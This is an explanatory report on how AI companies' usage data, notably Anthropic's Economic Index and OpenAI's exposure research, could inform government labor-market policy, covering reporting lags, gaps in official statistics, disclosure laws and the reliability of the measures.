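# Do AI companies' findings on jobs and society reach governments in time?

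## How a company's finding can reach a government decision

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hold records of how people use AI at work and in private life that no statistical agency has. Their researchers can sort these records by occupation and task and track changes from month to month. Governments could use findings from these records when they decide whether to retrain workers, extend unemployment benefits or leave the labor market alone, but a finding has to go through several steps before it changes what a government does.

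The route has seven steps:

1. An effect occurs. An insurance company, say, stops replacing the programmers who leave.
2. Some record captures it: a survey answer, a payroll file, the logs of a chatbot.
3. Someone analyzes the record.
4. The analyst publishes the result or passes it to a government in private.
5. An official reads it.
6. A legislature, a minister or an agency decides on a measure.
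7. An agency delivers the measure, by paying the benefit or opening the training course.

The *reporting lag* is the time between an event, such as a month of AI use, and the day a policymaker can read about it. The *response lag* is the time between a policymaker learning of a finding and a measure taking effect. If nobody in government opens a report for six months, those months delay the measure but count toward neither lag.

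A company can do a lot to shorten the reporting lag but very little to shorten the response lag. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of advanced AI, gives some idea of how long the later steps take even when they go fairly smoothly. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the act, legislators introduced it on January 7, 2025, and it became law on September 29. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, the act's effective date was January 1, 2026, and the governor had vetoed a stricter version in 2024. Even without counting the failed attempt, the law took almost a year to go from introduction to effect, though it mostly sets up reporting and pays no benefits.

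### Exposure and usage data

Computer programmers are a convenient example because they top Anthropic's own ranking. The US Department of Labor sponsors a database called O*NET that breaks each occupation down into tasks. *Exposure* is the share of those tasks that AI could do in principle. The most widely used estimates come from a 2023 project led from OpenAI, in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues scored every task in the database. They gave a task 1 if a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could on its own at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do that, and 0 otherwise. This method puts exposure at 94% for computer and mathematical occupations as a group.

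*Observed exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks for which people already use AI. Measuring it requires *usage data*, which are records of what people ask an AI system to do, grouped and stripped of identities by the company before analysis. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* combines the O*NET task list and the 2023 scores with Claude usage records published in the company's Economic Index. A task counts as covered if it is feasible for AI in principle and appears often enough in work-related use. Tasks that people hand over entirely to the model get full weight, and tasks they do together with it get half. The economists then average these weights across the occupation, counting each task in proportion to the time it takes. For example, a job with four tasks of equal length, two handed over completely, one shared and one untouched, would have an observed exposure of (1 + 1 + 0.5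 + 0) / 4, or about 63%.

Observed coverage is 75% for programmers and 33% for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, where 94% is feasible in theory. Some of the difference comes from law, habit or the need for a person to check the work. For instance, the 2023 scores rate authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing it. These percentages are not forecasts of layoffs, since a programmer with 75% coverage may be about to lose the job or may be doing twice as much work in it.

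The numbers are also less reliable than they look. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, traces how the 2023 scores have spread through policy work without the warnings their makers attached. It describes a replication in which Yin and colleagues gave the original scoring rules to three newer models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisory jobs and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Anthropic uses the 2023 scores in calculating observed exposure, so some of this uncertainty carries over into that measure.

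Usage data are detailed and quickly available. A log exists as soon as somebody has used the model, and it shows whether a programmer asked for an explanation or delegated the whole job. O*NET, the government's description of work, is updated much more slowly. Some of its data go back to 2006, and it rests on an average of 71 observations per occupation.

Usage data do not record hiring, wages or job counts. A log of someone asking Claude to repair a piece of code, for example, does not show whether the employer then canceled a vacancy. The data also cover only the company's own customers. Claude is popular for coding, which must be part of the reason programmers head the list, and a ranking based on another company's users might well look different. To find out what had happened to workers, Anthropic's economists had to use a government survey.

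### What official statistics leave out

That survey is the Current Population Survey, the source of the US unemployment rate. The Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). According to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*, interviewers try to reach about 60,000 households each month, and each household is interviewed eight times over 16 months. People count as unemployed if they had no job in the survey week and had looked for one in the past month. The rate leaves out people who have given up looking. A graduate looking for a first job counts as unemployed but has no previous occupation, so cannot be recorded as an unemployed programmer. This makes it hard to see what is happening in each occupation to some of the people AI might affect first.

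The share of households answering the survey fell from 90% in 2013 to 82% by February 2020, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More Than Missing Data* (2026). Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* reports that it fell to 64% in November 2025, the lowest in recent history, after a government shutdown during which the survey lost some data. The sample is the same size as in 1981, although the population it covers has grown by 61%. BLS calculates that each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago.

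How much this matters is debatable. BLS points out that response rates are a poor guide to bias, since people who do not answer may be much like those who do. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, consulted expert users of the monthly jobs report. GAO found in *Federal Statistics* (2026) that the report generally meets their needs and that BLS had met its own goals for precision, but the users complained that occasional large revisions make the figures less useful for timely decisions. Even an unbiased sample can be too small, especially for narrow questions. A survey that measures the national rate well may include too few programmers under 30 to show much about them.

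Mary Beech, a former Labor Department official, has gone through the federal sources one by one. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, concludes that they cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labor market. Her inventory, much shortened, looks like this:

| Source | How soon | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
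| Current Population Survey | Monthly | People who have stopped looking; in the monthly release, most detail on occupations |
| Unemployment insurance claims | Weekly | Everyone who does not file, including most independent contractors |
| Notices of mass layoffs | Before the layoff | Smaller employers and remote workers; the notices go to states and localities, not to the federal government |
| Linked records of employers and employees | After 4 to 6 months | Occupation |
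| Occupational wage survey | Yearly, after about 6 months | Independent contractors |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | How, and how much, a firm uses AI |

The last row is the government's main regular measure of AI use by firms. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to. The Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* reports that 38% of firms with 250 or more employees said they used AI in mid-June 2026, up from 30% in late December. Among firms with one to four employees, the share rose from 17% to 20%. Because the question about current use is yes or no, a firm that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot gives the same answer as one that has automated its call center.

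The Census Bureau also keeps linked records of employers and employees, which track individual workers from job to job, but it does not connect them to companies' replies about AI. One file might show that the insurance company in step 1 uses AI and another that its payroll has shrunk, but no official puts the two together. This makes *attribution*, deciding whether AI caused a given layoff or unfilled post, close to impossible with federal data alone. The Labor Department has announced a research hub to work on the problem, and members of Congress have proposed new reporting requirements.

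Companies' usage data on what AI does complement government agencies' statistics on what happens to workers.

### Duties to report, and what they cover

Governments now legally require companies to report information about some kinds of harm. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The larger companies must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally.

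The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three kinds of conduct: expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of the developer or user. Job losses are not in the definition and seem hard to fit into it, because layoffs happen at thousands of firms over months and none of the three kinds of conduct describes an employer lawfully buying software.

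The legislature's stated reasons are broader than the duties it created. In its findings, the legislature mentions companies' "internal research on their technologies' impacts" and the public's interest in access to information, which would cover research on employment. Under the act, the state's Department of Technology must also review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of catastrophic risk.

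European rules leave a little more room. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and providers can follow a code of practice to meet them. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives signatories deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from the day they learn of their model's involvement:

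- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

Signatories must also assess four named risks before they put a model on the market: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Employment is not among them. Companies also draw up their own list of further risks, and the code's examples include "economic security". The phrase echoes "public and economic security" in the EU AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models*. A company could interpret those words to include mass unemployment, but it could just as easily not. Even if it did, no incident-reporting deadline would fit. A company would have to tell the AI Office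 in Brussels within two days if its model helped to knock out a power grid, but it would have no deadline to report if it saw in its logs that customer service departments across Europe had handed most of their work to the model in a single quarter.

Under both texts, then, findings about jobs reach governments by *voluntary disclosure*, in which a company chooses to share data that the government cannot compel it to provide. Companies' own safety policies do not make up for the lack of a requirement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, one of which concerns sharing information with governments and other companies. On that criterion, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90%, Amazon 75% and Google DeepMind 50%. Seven of the 12 scored 25% or less. OpenAI, at 10%,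 mentioned working with governments but did not specify what it would tell them.

These scores measure companies' written policies, which may be better or worse than what the companies do. The policies deal with catastrophic risk, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean a company had promised to tell anyone about employment. Anthropic, for example, earned its 90% partly by promising to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its "ASL-2" security and deployment standard, and partly by promising to share findings about dangerous weapons capabilities.

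### What "in time" could mean

The same finding can arrive early enough for one purpose and too late for another. A programmer who loses a job in March needs help before their savings run out. A legislature that wants to fund retraining needs to know a year or more earlier, because laws take so long to pass. A government that hopes to influence how firms adopt AI would need evidence even earlier, before the firms have reorganized.

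Governments can also act only after the harm is done. Beech recalls that trade shocks displaced millions of American workers over five decades while the data and the programs meant to help them proved inadequate. Or governments can make the opposite mistake and spend money on a harm that never comes. Anthropic's economists cite a well-known estimate that about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate. A government that had retrained a quarter of the workforce because of that estimate would have wasted a great deal of money and people's time.

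Choosing between these errors is harder because the evidence often never settles. Economists still dispute how many jobs the United States lost to Chinese imports, and studies of industrial robots have reached opposite conclusions. The pandemic was the exception, since unemployment rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% in April and the cause was clear without a statistical model. Anthropic's economists suspect that AI's effects will be more like those of trade or the internet, building slowly and mixing with other changes in the economy.

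The right amount of evidence also depends on what the measure costs. If a program costs C and would prevent a loss of L, acting early pays on average once the probability of the harm exceeds C/L. A new survey question costs very little compared with the harm it might help limit, so even a slight chance of that harm justifies adding it. A national retraining scheme requires a much higher probability. This calculation leaves out the value of waiting to learn more, which raises the required probability for measures that are hard to reverse. It also assumes that the money reaches the right people, which is doubtful. Lund and colleagues report work by Manning and colleagues showing that the workers most exposed to AI tend to have savings, transferable skills and good networks. A program that chose recipients by exposure would therefore spend much of its budget on people relatively able to cope.

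### How much evidence should come first

Beech argues that better federal statistics should come first, because programs have to target particular occupations and places, and nobody can identify those with the current data. Anthropic's economists want to measure early for a related reason, which is that a method fixed before large effects arrive should identify them more reliably than an analysis put together afterwards. Neither argues for doing nothing in the meantime, but if policy design has to wait for data that take years to build, the practical result may be much the same.

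The EU code leans toward precaution. Its signatories accept that the precautionary principle matters most where scientific data do not yet allow a full assessment, and that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates when they identify risks. Usage data are well suited to that kind of extrapolation, but adoption alone does not show how jobs will change. Rapid uptake of AI among programmers could lead to fewer programmers or to more of them, and the offshoring estimate failed because it treated what firms could do as a guide to what they would do.

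Lund and colleagues try to avoid the problem by no longer making prediction the goal. They borrow Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's idea of "no regret" policies, whose value does not depend on any particular forecast. Stronger worker protections, technical expertise inside government and early-warning systems would be worth having whether AI displaces many workers or few. They also cite Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, who argue that AI's effect on workers depends on incentives and policy choices as well as on the technology. If that is right, waiting has consequences, because firms and developers keep making choices that shape the effect in the meantime.

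This is probably the most persuasive position of the three, but measures that suit every future tend to be general, and an employment office in Ohio can't learn from them whom to call. "No regret" is also an overstatement, since worker protections have drawbacks for some people, and people disagree about whether the protections are worth it.

The paper's more specific proposal is to plan for several scenarios and agree in advance on what would trigger each response. For example, a legislature might extend unemployment benefits automatically once unemployment among highly exposed workers has risen by a set amount more than among other workers. This moves the decision from sixth of the seven steps to before the first, which removes most of the response lag.

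The reporting lag remains, and a trigger can be no more sensitive than the statistic it uses. Anthropic's economists use the household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the least exposed. They estimate that this comparison could detect a difference of about one percentage point. The US labor force is roughly 170 million, so one percent of the most exposed quarter is more than 400,000 people.

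## Anthropic's Economic Index and its use by governments

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of public reports and datasets on what people do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It supplies the usage data behind the observed exposure figures. Anthropic published the first report in February 2025 and the sixth in June 2026. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the fifth report, describes the aim as understanding AI's economic effects as early as possible, so that researchers and policymakers have "adequate time to prepare".

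The reports come out quickly, roughly three to eight weeks after the period they cover, but their influence on what governments do is much less clear.

### How Anthropic makes the index

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, and later releases have kept its main steps. They drew one million conversations from a single week in December 2024 on Claude.ai, the chat website. The sample included free and individual paid accounts but not business customers. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, added traffic from the API, the interface through which companies and developers connect Claude to their own software.

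Claude, not Anthropic's researchers, reads the sampled conversations, using a tool first called Clio and now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic likens it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories and how common each one is. The first report also included a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. This protects people whose requests are so unusual that the topic alone might identify them.

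The next step is to match each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. It has too many tasks for Claude to take in at once, so Handa and colleagues had Claude arrange them as a tree, with 12 broad headings at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and 19,530 tasks at the bottom. Claude first decides whether a conversation might involve an occupational task. If so, it picks a broad heading, then a narrower one under it, then a task. On average, it chooses among no more than a few dozen options at a time. Where several occupations share a task, each gets an equal fraction of the conversation. In the second release, *Insights from Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025), Anthropic dropped the opening question about occupational relevance and found similar results.

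Claude also sorts conversations by how it and the user divide the work. The index counts a conversation as *automation* if the user hands over a whole task with little discussion (a "directive" conversation) or mostly passes back results such as error messages (a "feedback loop"). It counts a conversation as *augmentation* if the user and Claude revise something together, or if the user asks Claude to explain something or check work the user has already done.

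In *Economic primitives*, the fourth report, Anthropic (2026) added five measures, which Claude again produces by answering questions about each conversation:

- Task complexity: how long a person would need without AI, how long the work took with it, and whether the conversation contained several tasks
- Skills: whether the user could have done the task alone, and how many years of education it takes to understand the request and the reply
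- Purpose: work, coursework or personal use
- Autonomy: how much the user leaves Claude to decide, from 1 to 5
- Success: whether Claude completed the task, in Claude's own judgment

Autonomy differs from automation. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French delegates the whole job but leaves Claude very little to decide.

### One conversation, from chat to statistic

Suppose an accountant pastes a short Python script into Claude.ai because it keeps stopping with an error. Claude proposes a fix. The accountant runs it, pastes back a different error, and the next version works.

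If this conversation is sampled, Claude first classifies it as possibly occupational. It then works down a hierarchy of tasks, from a broad heading for information technology to a narrower one for programming and debugging, and finally to the task of modifying software to correct errors. According to Anthropic, that was the most common task on Claude.ai in November 2025, at 6% of use. If two occupations share the task, each is credited with half the conversation. Because the accountant mostly relayed error messages, the conversation is classed as a feedback loop, which counts as automation. For the newer measures, Claude might estimate that the work would take an hour without AI and ten minutes with it, rate the language at 13 years of education and the autonomy at 3, and record the purpose as work and the outcome as a success.

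After that, only the totals remain. The index counts the conversation as automated programming, although no programmer took part. The conversation means less work for a programmer only if the accountant would otherwise have called the IT department, and the totals don't show whether the accountant would have done that, spent the afternoon on the script or given up.

### The releases and their reporting lags

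In the table below, the reporting lag runs from the last day of each sample to the day of publication. Anthropic (2025) gives the date of the first release in its dataset notes. Axios' *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption* (2025) places the third sample in early August. For the sixth report, Anthropic switched from sampling single weeks to sampling some conversations every day, over a period that includes the April tax deadline and May 2026. The table uses the date of the last update shown on Anthropic's page for the index as that report's publication date.

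| Report | Data from | Published | Reporting lag | Main numbers for Claude.ai, unless noted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues | December 16–23, 2024 | February 10, 2025 | 49 days | 37% of use on computer and mathematical tasks; 57% augmentation, 43% automation |
| Anthropic, *Insights from Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 11 days in February and March 2025 | March 27, 2025 | About 3 weeks | 40% computer and mathematical; 57% augmentation |
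| Appel and colleagues | Early August 2025 | September 15, 2025 | 5 to 6 weeks | 37% computer and mathematical; 49% automation, 47% augmentation; 77% automation in the API |
| Anthropic, *Economic primitives* | November 13–20, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | 56 days | 34% computer and mathematical; 52% augmentation, 45% automation; 67% of tasks successful |
| Anthropic, *Learning curves* | February 5–12, 2026 | March 24, 2026 | 40 days | 35% computer and mathematical; ten most common tasks down from 24% to 19% of use; personal use up from 35% to 42% |
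| Anthropic, sixth report | April and May 2026, sampled daily | June 26, 2026 | About 4 weeks after the end of May | 93% of chat and Cowork conversations produced an identifiable output; 10% of surveyed users thought they were likely to lose their jobs within a year |

These lags are short compared with those of most federal sources that have any detail on occupations. The occupational wage survey, for example, comes out only once a year. But the household survey is monthly, so the index is not much faster than the unemployment rate, though it adds detail about tasks.

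The lag is shortest at publication and grows until the next release. On the day before the third release, in September 2025, the newest index data were from early March, about six months earlier. The lag was similar in early December 2026, when Anthropic's economics page featured several newer studies but no index report later than June's. An official who looked up the index then would have been reading about the previous spring.

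Sampling single weeks also left gaps. The main samples of the first five releases add up to about 40 days out of 14 months. If customer service departments had handed a lot of their work to Claude in April 2025, the index could not have picked this up until August, and officials could not have read about it until mid-September. Daily sampling removes the gaps, but it helps officials only if Anthropic also publishes more often.

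Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 just after the November 2025 sample, so the data that readers saw eight weeks later, in January, showed how people had used earlier models.

The third and fourth releases show how a quick finding can mislead. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues reported that automation had overtaken augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time. An official worried about displacement could reasonably have taken this as a warning. Four months later, Anthropic reported that augmentation was ahead again and that the spike in automation in August had overstated how quickly it was growing.

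Part of the August result seems to have come from Anthropic's switch to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, to sort the conversations. When Appel and colleagues sorted them with the older Sonnet 3.7, automation came to 45% rather than 49%. About 4% of conversations fit neither category. If that share stayed the same under the older model, augmentation would have been about 51%, still ahead of automation. Directive use rose significantly whichever model did the sorting, so the trend was probably real even if automation hadn't overtaken augmentation. Anthropic changed the sorting model again for the November data, to Sonnet 4.5. It calls the effects of such changes modest, but the four-point difference in the August data is as large as the whole fall in automation that it reported between August and November.

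Estimates for US states have shifted in the same way. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude use per person would even out across the states in two to five years, but warned that the estimate was based on changes over three months. By March, it had raised the estimate to five to nine years. A state government that had planned its training budget around the first estimate would have had to redo it ten weeks later.

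### Citations and decisions

Anthropic releases the Economic Index data under a license that lets anyone reuse it if they credit the source. A central bank or statistics office can therefore use the data without asking the company, which makes official use hard to trace.

Citations are weak evidence of influence. If a central bank governor quotes the index in a speech, or a parliamentary committee prints one of its charts, someone in government has read it. That completes the fifth of the seven steps from an effect to a measure. The sixth step requires the data to affect a decision, and a rough test is whether a different number would have changed what the official chose. A governor who mentions 49% automation in a speech would probably have reached the same conclusion at 45%. But a law that released retraining money once automation passed 47% would release it at 49% and not at 45%.

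The outside users that *Economic primitives* mentions are academics. The economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used the split between automation and augmentation in a 2025 study of the labor market. Anthropic then cited their study in its policy proposals as evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The usage data thus contributed to policy proposals through an academic study, but the proposals were Anthropic's own. Agreements to share index data with governments abroad give officials better access to the data, but access does not mean that officials have used it to make a decision.

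Anthropic's own policy proposals make little use of the index, which suggests that it is a limited basis for policy. The *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the index as a contribution to measurement and does not name any government decision that relied on it. It proposes the unemployment rate as the main trigger for government help. It cites an index report for only one finding, that people use Claude more in the United States than in any other country, which is one of its two reasons for starting with American policy.

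The unemployment rate is a sensible choice because voters and courts understand it, a public agency measures it, and it shows that people are out of work. A legislature would find it hard to defend a benefit that started or stopped because Anthropic had changed the model that labels its conversations.

The index is better suited to decisions that do little harm if they turn out to be wrong. Between August and November 2025, for example, office and administrative tasks rose by three percentage points to 13% of API traffic, and Anthropic took this as a sign that businesses were automating routine back-office work. A statistics agency could respond by interviewing more office clerks, or by adding a question about AI to a survey they already answer. Either step would waste little time or money if the rise turned out to come from a few large customers.

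### How far the data can be trusted

All the data come from one company's customers. In the survey Anthropic published with the sixth report, about 30% of roughly 9,700 users worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment. Women were 12% of respondents. The survey leaves out infrequent users, so it represents even Claude's customers imperfectly, but computer and mathematical work makes up a similar share of the usage data.

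The same survey shows that the tasks people use Claude for can be a poor guide to their occupations. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. This is probably because managers use Claude for writing, analysis and code, which are classified in the index under the occupations that usually do that work. A labor ministry that used the index to identify which workers were changing how they work would largely miss managers.

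Changes in the product can also look like changes in the economy. Appel and colleagues found that searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% of use, probably because Claude had gained web search. *Learning curves* reports that coding was moving from the chat website to the API, where Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, breaks a job into many small requests. Anthropic expects this move to signal more imminent changes for the workers concerned, because people supervise API work less closely. Someone who looked only at the chat website would have seen coding's share fall and might have concluded that programmers had less to worry about.

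A falling share is easy to misread, because the number of conversations can still be growing. Computer and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of Claude.ai use in March 2025 to 34% in November. If total use had doubled in that time, the number of these conversations would have grown by 70%. Growth of that kind matters more to a programmer's prospects than coding's share of the total.

### Errors in the sorting

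Handa and colleagues checked 150 classified conversations by hand. They judged the broad heading acceptable in 95% of cases, the narrower one in 91% and the final task in 86%. They judged the label for the collaboration pattern, such as "directive" or "feedback loop", to be the best one in 91%. With only 150 cases, the margin of error on the 86% is five to six percentage points either way. The conversations were also unusual, because the researchers could read only those on which users had submitted feedback.

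Errors of this size hardly affect a finding such as "coding is the most common use", but they matter more for rare tasks. If 14% of a million conversations were assigned to the wrong task, that would be 140,000 errors, an average of about seven for every task in the database. The threshold for counting a task as in use was 15 conversations. Because errors cluster on similar tasks, some rare tasks could pass the threshold on errors alone.

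This affects one of the most quotable figures in the index. Handa and colleagues found that people used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations. By early 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 49%. But the later figure counts every task seen in any release, so it can rise simply because Anthropic has taken more samples, and it cannot fall even if people stop using Claude for some tasks.

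The measures added in January 2026 are even rougher. Anthropic tested them mainly for "directional accuracy", meaning that a higher score should usually go with more of the thing measured, and warns against treating any of them as exact. Another problem with the success rate is that Claude grades its own work. It judged 67% of tasks on Claude.ai successful and 49% of those in the API. But each API record is a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer job, so some apparent failures may be unfinished jobs.

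### What usage data miss about employment

Usage data contain nothing on hiring, pay or layoffs, so Anthropic has also interviewed people directly. *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Usage data would barely show this, because a team that stops recruiting looks the same as one that keeps growing if both use Claude for the same tasks. The sample is small, self-selected and limited to one company's customers, but it suggests that a government that waited for layoff notices could miss most of AI's effect on jobs.

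According to Anthropic, 10% of surveyed users thought they were likely to lose their jobs, and 38% of that group, or about 4% of all respondents, named AI as the reason. Respondents were more pessimistic about junior colleagues. Over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing their job within a year. These are the opinions of people who chose to use AI often.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

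Anthropic chooses what the index measures, and outsiders cannot check the results against the conversations. Lund and colleagues complain that policy writers repeat the 2023 exposure scores without their makers' warnings. Policy writers could easily do the same with the index, and independent researchers would have little evidence to correct them with. Anthropic concedes much of this in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, writing that analyses published by AI companies often answer the companies' own questions and that real oversight needs outside researchers.

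Anthropic responded with a pilot in the spring of 2026. The partners were research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR; none was a government agency. Each designed a study and ran it on roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but had no other say over the findings.

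The Stanford group found that people set the direction while Claude assisted in almost three quarters of conversations, and that over half of all conversations involved handing Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The index for November 2025 classed 45% of conversations as automation. The samples differ, and the findings are compatible because a person can direct a job and still delegate it. But the choice of question matters, because a minister who read only that people direct the work would probably be less worried than one who read only the automation figure.

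Giving outside groups access did not solve the problem of errors. Anthropic reports that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that these mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. Its own researchers address this by rewording a question many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not, because each new attempt would have needed another privacy review. They practiced on a public collection of chats instead, but some questions that had worked well there worked poorly on Claude's traffic. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive and has not decided how far to expand it. A statistics agency that wanted to audit the index would face the same obstacles unless a law gave it more access than the outside groups had.

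### Anthropic's proposals to the US government

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic says that one company's data "cannot tell the whole story". It asks for more money for statistical agencies and for requirements that AI companies, including Anthropic, and other firms report how they deploy AI and how it affects workers. It wants several things measured, including usage rates, intensity of use and productivity. It does not propose a reporting schedule or a penalty for companies that fail to report.

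It also proposes a small government unit to track AI's spread through the economy sector by sector, test whether institutions could absorb a shock, and flag early signs that should trigger a response. The unit would be modeled on the Council of Economic Advisers, which the United States created for the transition after the Second World War. It would mainly help with the fifth step, where someone in government has to read and understand the evidence.

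Governments also need to prepare their payment systems. Many states run unemployment insurance on old software, and during the pandemic they took months to implement emergency benefit extensions. A better index would not have helped the people waiting for those benefits, because the delay came after the government had decided what to do.

Beyond this groundwork, Anthropic sorts its proposals by how bad unemployment gets:

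| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with workers changing jobs faster than usual | Investment accounts for all Americans, partly funded with shares in AI companies; insurance for people who take lower-paid jobs; tax credits for firms that retrain and keep workers; training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; help for workers in the hardest-hit industries; payments to people whose benefits have run out; rules and incentives to slow displacement |
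| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support; study of new taxes, including levies on AI use, and of a universal basic income |

The automatic extensions resemble the pre-agreed triggers that Lund and colleagues propose. The extended benefits program, which dates from 1970, already has triggers, but Anthropic argues that they can fire late and unevenly across states.

The thresholds are less convincing. A rise from 5% to 10% would mean about 8.5 million more people out of work before the second set of measures began. If firms mostly stop hiring, as the interviews suggest, some young people will give up looking for work and no longer be counted in the unemployment rate. Anthropic recognizes that the rate can miss things and recommends also watching wages, labor force participation and underemployment, but it does not set trigger levels for them. The top threshold is also vague, because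 Anthropic does not say whether it means the April 2020 peak or the much higher Great Depression peak of about 25%.

The unemployment rate also cannot show what caused a rise in unemployment. It passed 10% during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI. The cause hardly matters for unemployment benefits, because people need the money however they lost their jobs. It matters a great deal for rules that slow the adoption of AI, because in an ordinary recession they could hold back firms that had nothing to do with the job losses. Anthropic intends its thresholds to apply to disruption caused by AI, so someone would first have to determine whether AI was the cause, and the available statistics cannot yet show that.

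### A company proposing its own regulation

An obvious objection is that Anthropic stands to gain from rules it helps to design. A reporting requirement would force its competitors to build something like the index, which Anthropic already has. The tax credits would go to firms that keep their workers while adopting AI, and some of those firms would be Anthropic's customers. Anthropic also writes that any rules on the pace of displacement must apply to the whole field, because a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market". That is a reasonable argument for regulation, though it also serves the company's interest.

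The framework also includes costs to Anthropic. Anthropic lists levies on AI use, measured by computing power, revenue or tokens (the units of text that models process), as a possible source of funds, and says it is willing to pay its fair share. Most of these costs are in the part for the most extreme unemployment, though, where Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies. The exception is the shares in AI companies that would help fund the investment accounts, because the accounts are meant to start now, but Anthropic leaves open whether companies would give up the shares or the government would buy them.

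The reporting requirement looks like the strongest part of the framework, even though the proposal serves Anthropic's interests. The index is a voluntary disclosure, so Anthropic can change it, delay it or stop publishing it at any time. A legal duty to report would prevent that and would also cover users of other companies' models. Much would depend on who wrote the definitions. If every company could choose its own sorting model and its own definition of automation, a government might receive several indexes that it could not compare. A public agency could require the same questions, the same sampling periods, and totals as well as shares. Anthropic would then have to produce numbers it had not chosen, and its competitors would have less reason to complain that it had written the rules for itself.

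## OpenAI's economic research and the dispute over what it publishes

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began publishing research on AI and jobs almost two years before Anthropic released its index. Before that, *Economic impacts research at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2022) invited outside economists to study the company's language models, partly to help governments reduce "the risk of economic harms from AI". Since December 2025, OpenAI has been accused of becoming reluctant to publish unwelcome findings about those harms. If the accusation is true, governments are missing the results they most need and can't easily tell that they are missing them.

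### "GPTs are GPTs"

Anthropic still uses the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and the fourth at the University of Pennsylvania. The title is a pun meaning that generative pretrained transformers, the models behind ChatGPT, are general-purpose technologies. Economists use that term for inventions, such as the steam engine, that spread through a whole economy.

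The researchers took 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks from O*NET. Human annotators and GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, each scored the tasks by how much time a language model could save. The researchers had adjusted GPT-4's instructions so that its scores agreed with a sample of their own scores. They then used BLS employment figures to convert the scores into shares of the workforce.

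"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that about 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected. These estimates depend heavily on what counts as AI. By the human annotators' scores, only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to a language model alone. With additional software and other kinds of generative AI, the share rose to as much as 49%. Exposure was generally higher in better-paid jobs and in jobs that rely on programming and writing, and lower in jobs that rely on science and critical thinking.

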